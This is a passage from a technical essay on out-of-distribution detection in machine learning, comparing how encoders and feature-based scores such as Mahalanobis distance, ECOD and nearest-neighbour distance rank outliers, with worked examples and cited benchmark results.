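The choice of encoder affects AUROC far more than the choice of score. Replacing MAE with DINOv2 raises the AUROC of all three scores by more than 0.26, whereas the scores differ from each other by at most 0.065 within a row. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of images, so its features may retain much of the pixel detail that misleads density scores. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the density score on MAE features had an AUROC of 0.414, which is worse than chance. A reversal like the one with house numbers can therefore also occur in feature space.

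Ding and colleagues also trained many density models with different settings on DINOv2 features, and the models that fit familiar data better detected outliers better. Zhang and colleagues had shown that a better fit does not necessarily improve detection when models are trained on pixels. The DINOv2 trend is what one would expect if the outliers roughly satisfy the condition above in that feature space, but a trend with one encoder is limited evidence.

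### What a lossy encoder discards

An encoder that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features can give different images the same features, so it is not a reparameterisation and can change the density ratio.

Suppose an encoder gives several inputs the same code z. The probability of z under each distribution is the sum of the probabilities of those inputs. Dividing the two sums gives

P(z)/Q(z) = average of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs x with code z

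where the average weights each input by its probability under the background q. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

In the earlier example, a vet's patients were 66% cats, 30% dogs and 4% tortoises, and another clinic's were 50%, 40% and 10%. The ratios were 1.32 for cats, 0.75 for dogs and 0.4 for tortoises. If the encoder records only whether the patient has fur, cats and dogs share a ratio of 96%/90%, or 1.07, which is the average of 1.32 and 0.75 with weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The AUROC of the ratio then falls from 0.59 to 0.53, and no detector that uses only the encoder's output can recover the difference.

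In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect photographs of dogs as out-of-distribution. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because the network had not been trained to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance, a common feature-based score, had an AUROC of only 0.537.

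Suppose, as an idealised case, that the encoder reduced every image to "aeroplane", "pet" or "truck". All three codes would be equally common in the familiar data, so a score based on their probability would have an AUROC of 0.5. Someone who knew that the outliers were dogs could reach 0.83, but only by treating every cat as just as suspicious as the dogs.

Discarding information can improve a density score, which is usually far from optimal, even though it can never improve the best possible detector. Removing differences in brightness or texture helps, for example, if they dominate the density but are unrelated to the outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given set of outliers, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. With one encoder, however, the directions that worked best for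 one set of outliers worsened detection of two other sets. Choosing features well therefore requires the same knowledge of the outliers as choosing a background.

They also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features to estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder outlier sets. A non-linear classifier might do better, so the remaining error may not all come from information the encoder lost.

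### Invariance to fewer maps

Once someone has chosen a feature space, full invariance is no longer the aim, but it is still useful to know which further changes would matter. Scaling a feature or rotating the feature space seems an especially arbitrary choice. The common feature-based scores protect against different changes:

| Score | Changes that preserve the ranking | A change that can alter it |
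|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Taking logarithms of the features |
| Tail fractions of each feature | Any increasing map of each feature separately | Rotating the feature space |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Rotations, reflections, shifts and a common change of scale | Doubling one feature |

#### Mahalanobis distance

For each class k, one computes the average feature vector μ_k, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages. The squared distance of a feature vector z from class k is

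MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The score is the smallest of these values, and a high score indicates an outlier. If an invertible linear map A changes z to Az, it also changes μ_k to Aμ_k and Σ to AΣAᵀ, and A cancels from the formula. The distance stays the same even if one re-estimates the averages and covariance, whereas retraining a neural density model can change which inputs it flags as outliers. People often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ to make it invertible, and the distance is then only approximately invariant.

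A fully invariant score must be constant, and a similar argument gives a weaker restriction on scores that are invariant only under linear maps. If the in-distribution features follow a single normal distribution, then for any two points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean, some linear map swaps them without changing the distribution. The score must therefore be the same at both points, but it can still vary with the distance.

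*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) states that the smallest Mahalanobis distance is the optimal score if each class is normal and the outliers are uniform in feature space. This is exact for one class but only approximate for several, because the density sums over all the classes while the score uses only the nearest. In the earlier example of two classes with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1, the points 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from the nearest class, but the density is 0.24 at 0 and 0.12 at 2. When the classes are equally common, the densities of points with the same score differ by at most a factor equal to the number of classes, which is small compared with typical differences in density between feature vectors.

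Non-linear changes to the representation can matter more than linear ones. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis distance correlates strongly with the length of the feature vector, so outliers with short feature vectors can be mistaken for in-distribution data. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 let the detector catch them.

#### Tail fractions

*ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a detector for tabular data that handles each column separately. It computes the fraction of the column's values that are at most as large as the input's (the left tail) and the fraction that are at least as large (the right tail). It then sums the negative logarithms of the left-tail fractions over all columns, does the same for the right tail, and computes a third total that uses one tail per column. The score is the largest of the three totals. ECOD ranked first among twelve detectors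 over 30 datasets. *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier detector by some of the same researchers, also uses tail probabilities.

The first two totals depend only on the order of the values in each column, so any increasing map leaves them unchanged. On pixel data, gamma correction would not change them, but conversion to HSV could, because it mixes the three channels. The third total is less stable because the sign of the column's skewness determines which tail it uses, and an increasing map can change that sign. If X is normal, for example, exp(X) is skewed to the right and −exp(−X) to the left.

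ECOD also treats the columns as independent, so it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.95. The point (1, 1) is ordinary, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while (1, −1) is very unusual, with a squared distance of 40. Yet the larger of ECOD's first two totals is 3.7 for the ordinary point and 2.0 for the unusual one.

#### Nearest neighbours

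*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scores an image by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest training features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. This distance is large where training features are sparse, so it gives a rough density estimate without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. It offers the least protection of the three because it relies on ordinary distance, so doubling one feature can reverse a ranking, as it can with the length of the data gradient.

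Sun and colleagues rescale feature vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, and report that distances between the raw features of a standard classifier work poorly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images, their detector accepted 29% of outliers on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. On individual outlier sets, the Mahalanobis distance was better for house numbers (9% against 28%) but much worse for one set of scenes (68% against 19%).

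Changing the encoder made a bigger difference than changing the score. The detector accepted only 11% of outliers when its encoder was trained to place images of the same class close together in feature space.

### A ratio between normal distributions

Choosing a representation doesn't rule out choosing a denominator as well. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more normal distribution, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the familiar features regardless of class. They subtract the distance from it:

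RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

This relative Mahalanobis distance is a density ratio in disguise. The log-density of a normal distribution is minus half the squared distance, minus half the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, minus a constant. So

log( p_k(z)/p₀(z) ) = −½ RMD_k(z) + ½ log( det Σ₀/det Σ )

The last term is the same for every input and class, so taking the smallest relative distance over the classes is equivalent to taking the largest density ratio, with the class-blind distribution as the background. As with ratios of fitted networks, fitting new normal distributions after a non-linear map can change the result.

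The change raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on the test that separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. On requests to a digital assistant, with features from the pretrained language model BERT, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After BERT was finetuned on the familiar requests, however, the plain distance did slightly better (0.979 against 0.976). Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that finetuning had already removed most of the features that don't help distinguish the classes.

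In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class distributions and the background nearly coincide, so their contributions to the score cancel. This removes noise, but an outlier could be a hundred standard deviations away in such a direction and still look normal.

### What the encoder contributes

A background specifies what the outliers might be, and one can sample from it or replace it. An encoder contributes similar knowledge less explicitly, through its training images, labels and task. The labels aeroplane, cat and truck, for example, did not require the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs. ViT was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, so it may already have learned to recognise many of the things later used as outliers.

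This knowledge can be specific to one kind of image. Ding and colleagues used tissue without tumours as the familiar data and tissue with tumours as the outliers. The density score's AUROC was 0.894 with features from an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue, and 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The detector was trained without tumour images in both cases, so the improvement came from the encoder.

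A good encoder doesn't remove the dependence on representation either. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model uses a smooth invertible map to convert each feature vector into a point under a simple normal distribution. They used the density of the feature vector as one score and the density of that point as another, so both scores come from the same fitted distribution and differ only in representation. For near outliers to CIFAR-10, changing from the features to the new coordinates cut the share of accepted outliers from 58% to 40%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On CIFAR-100, the same change made detection slightly worse.
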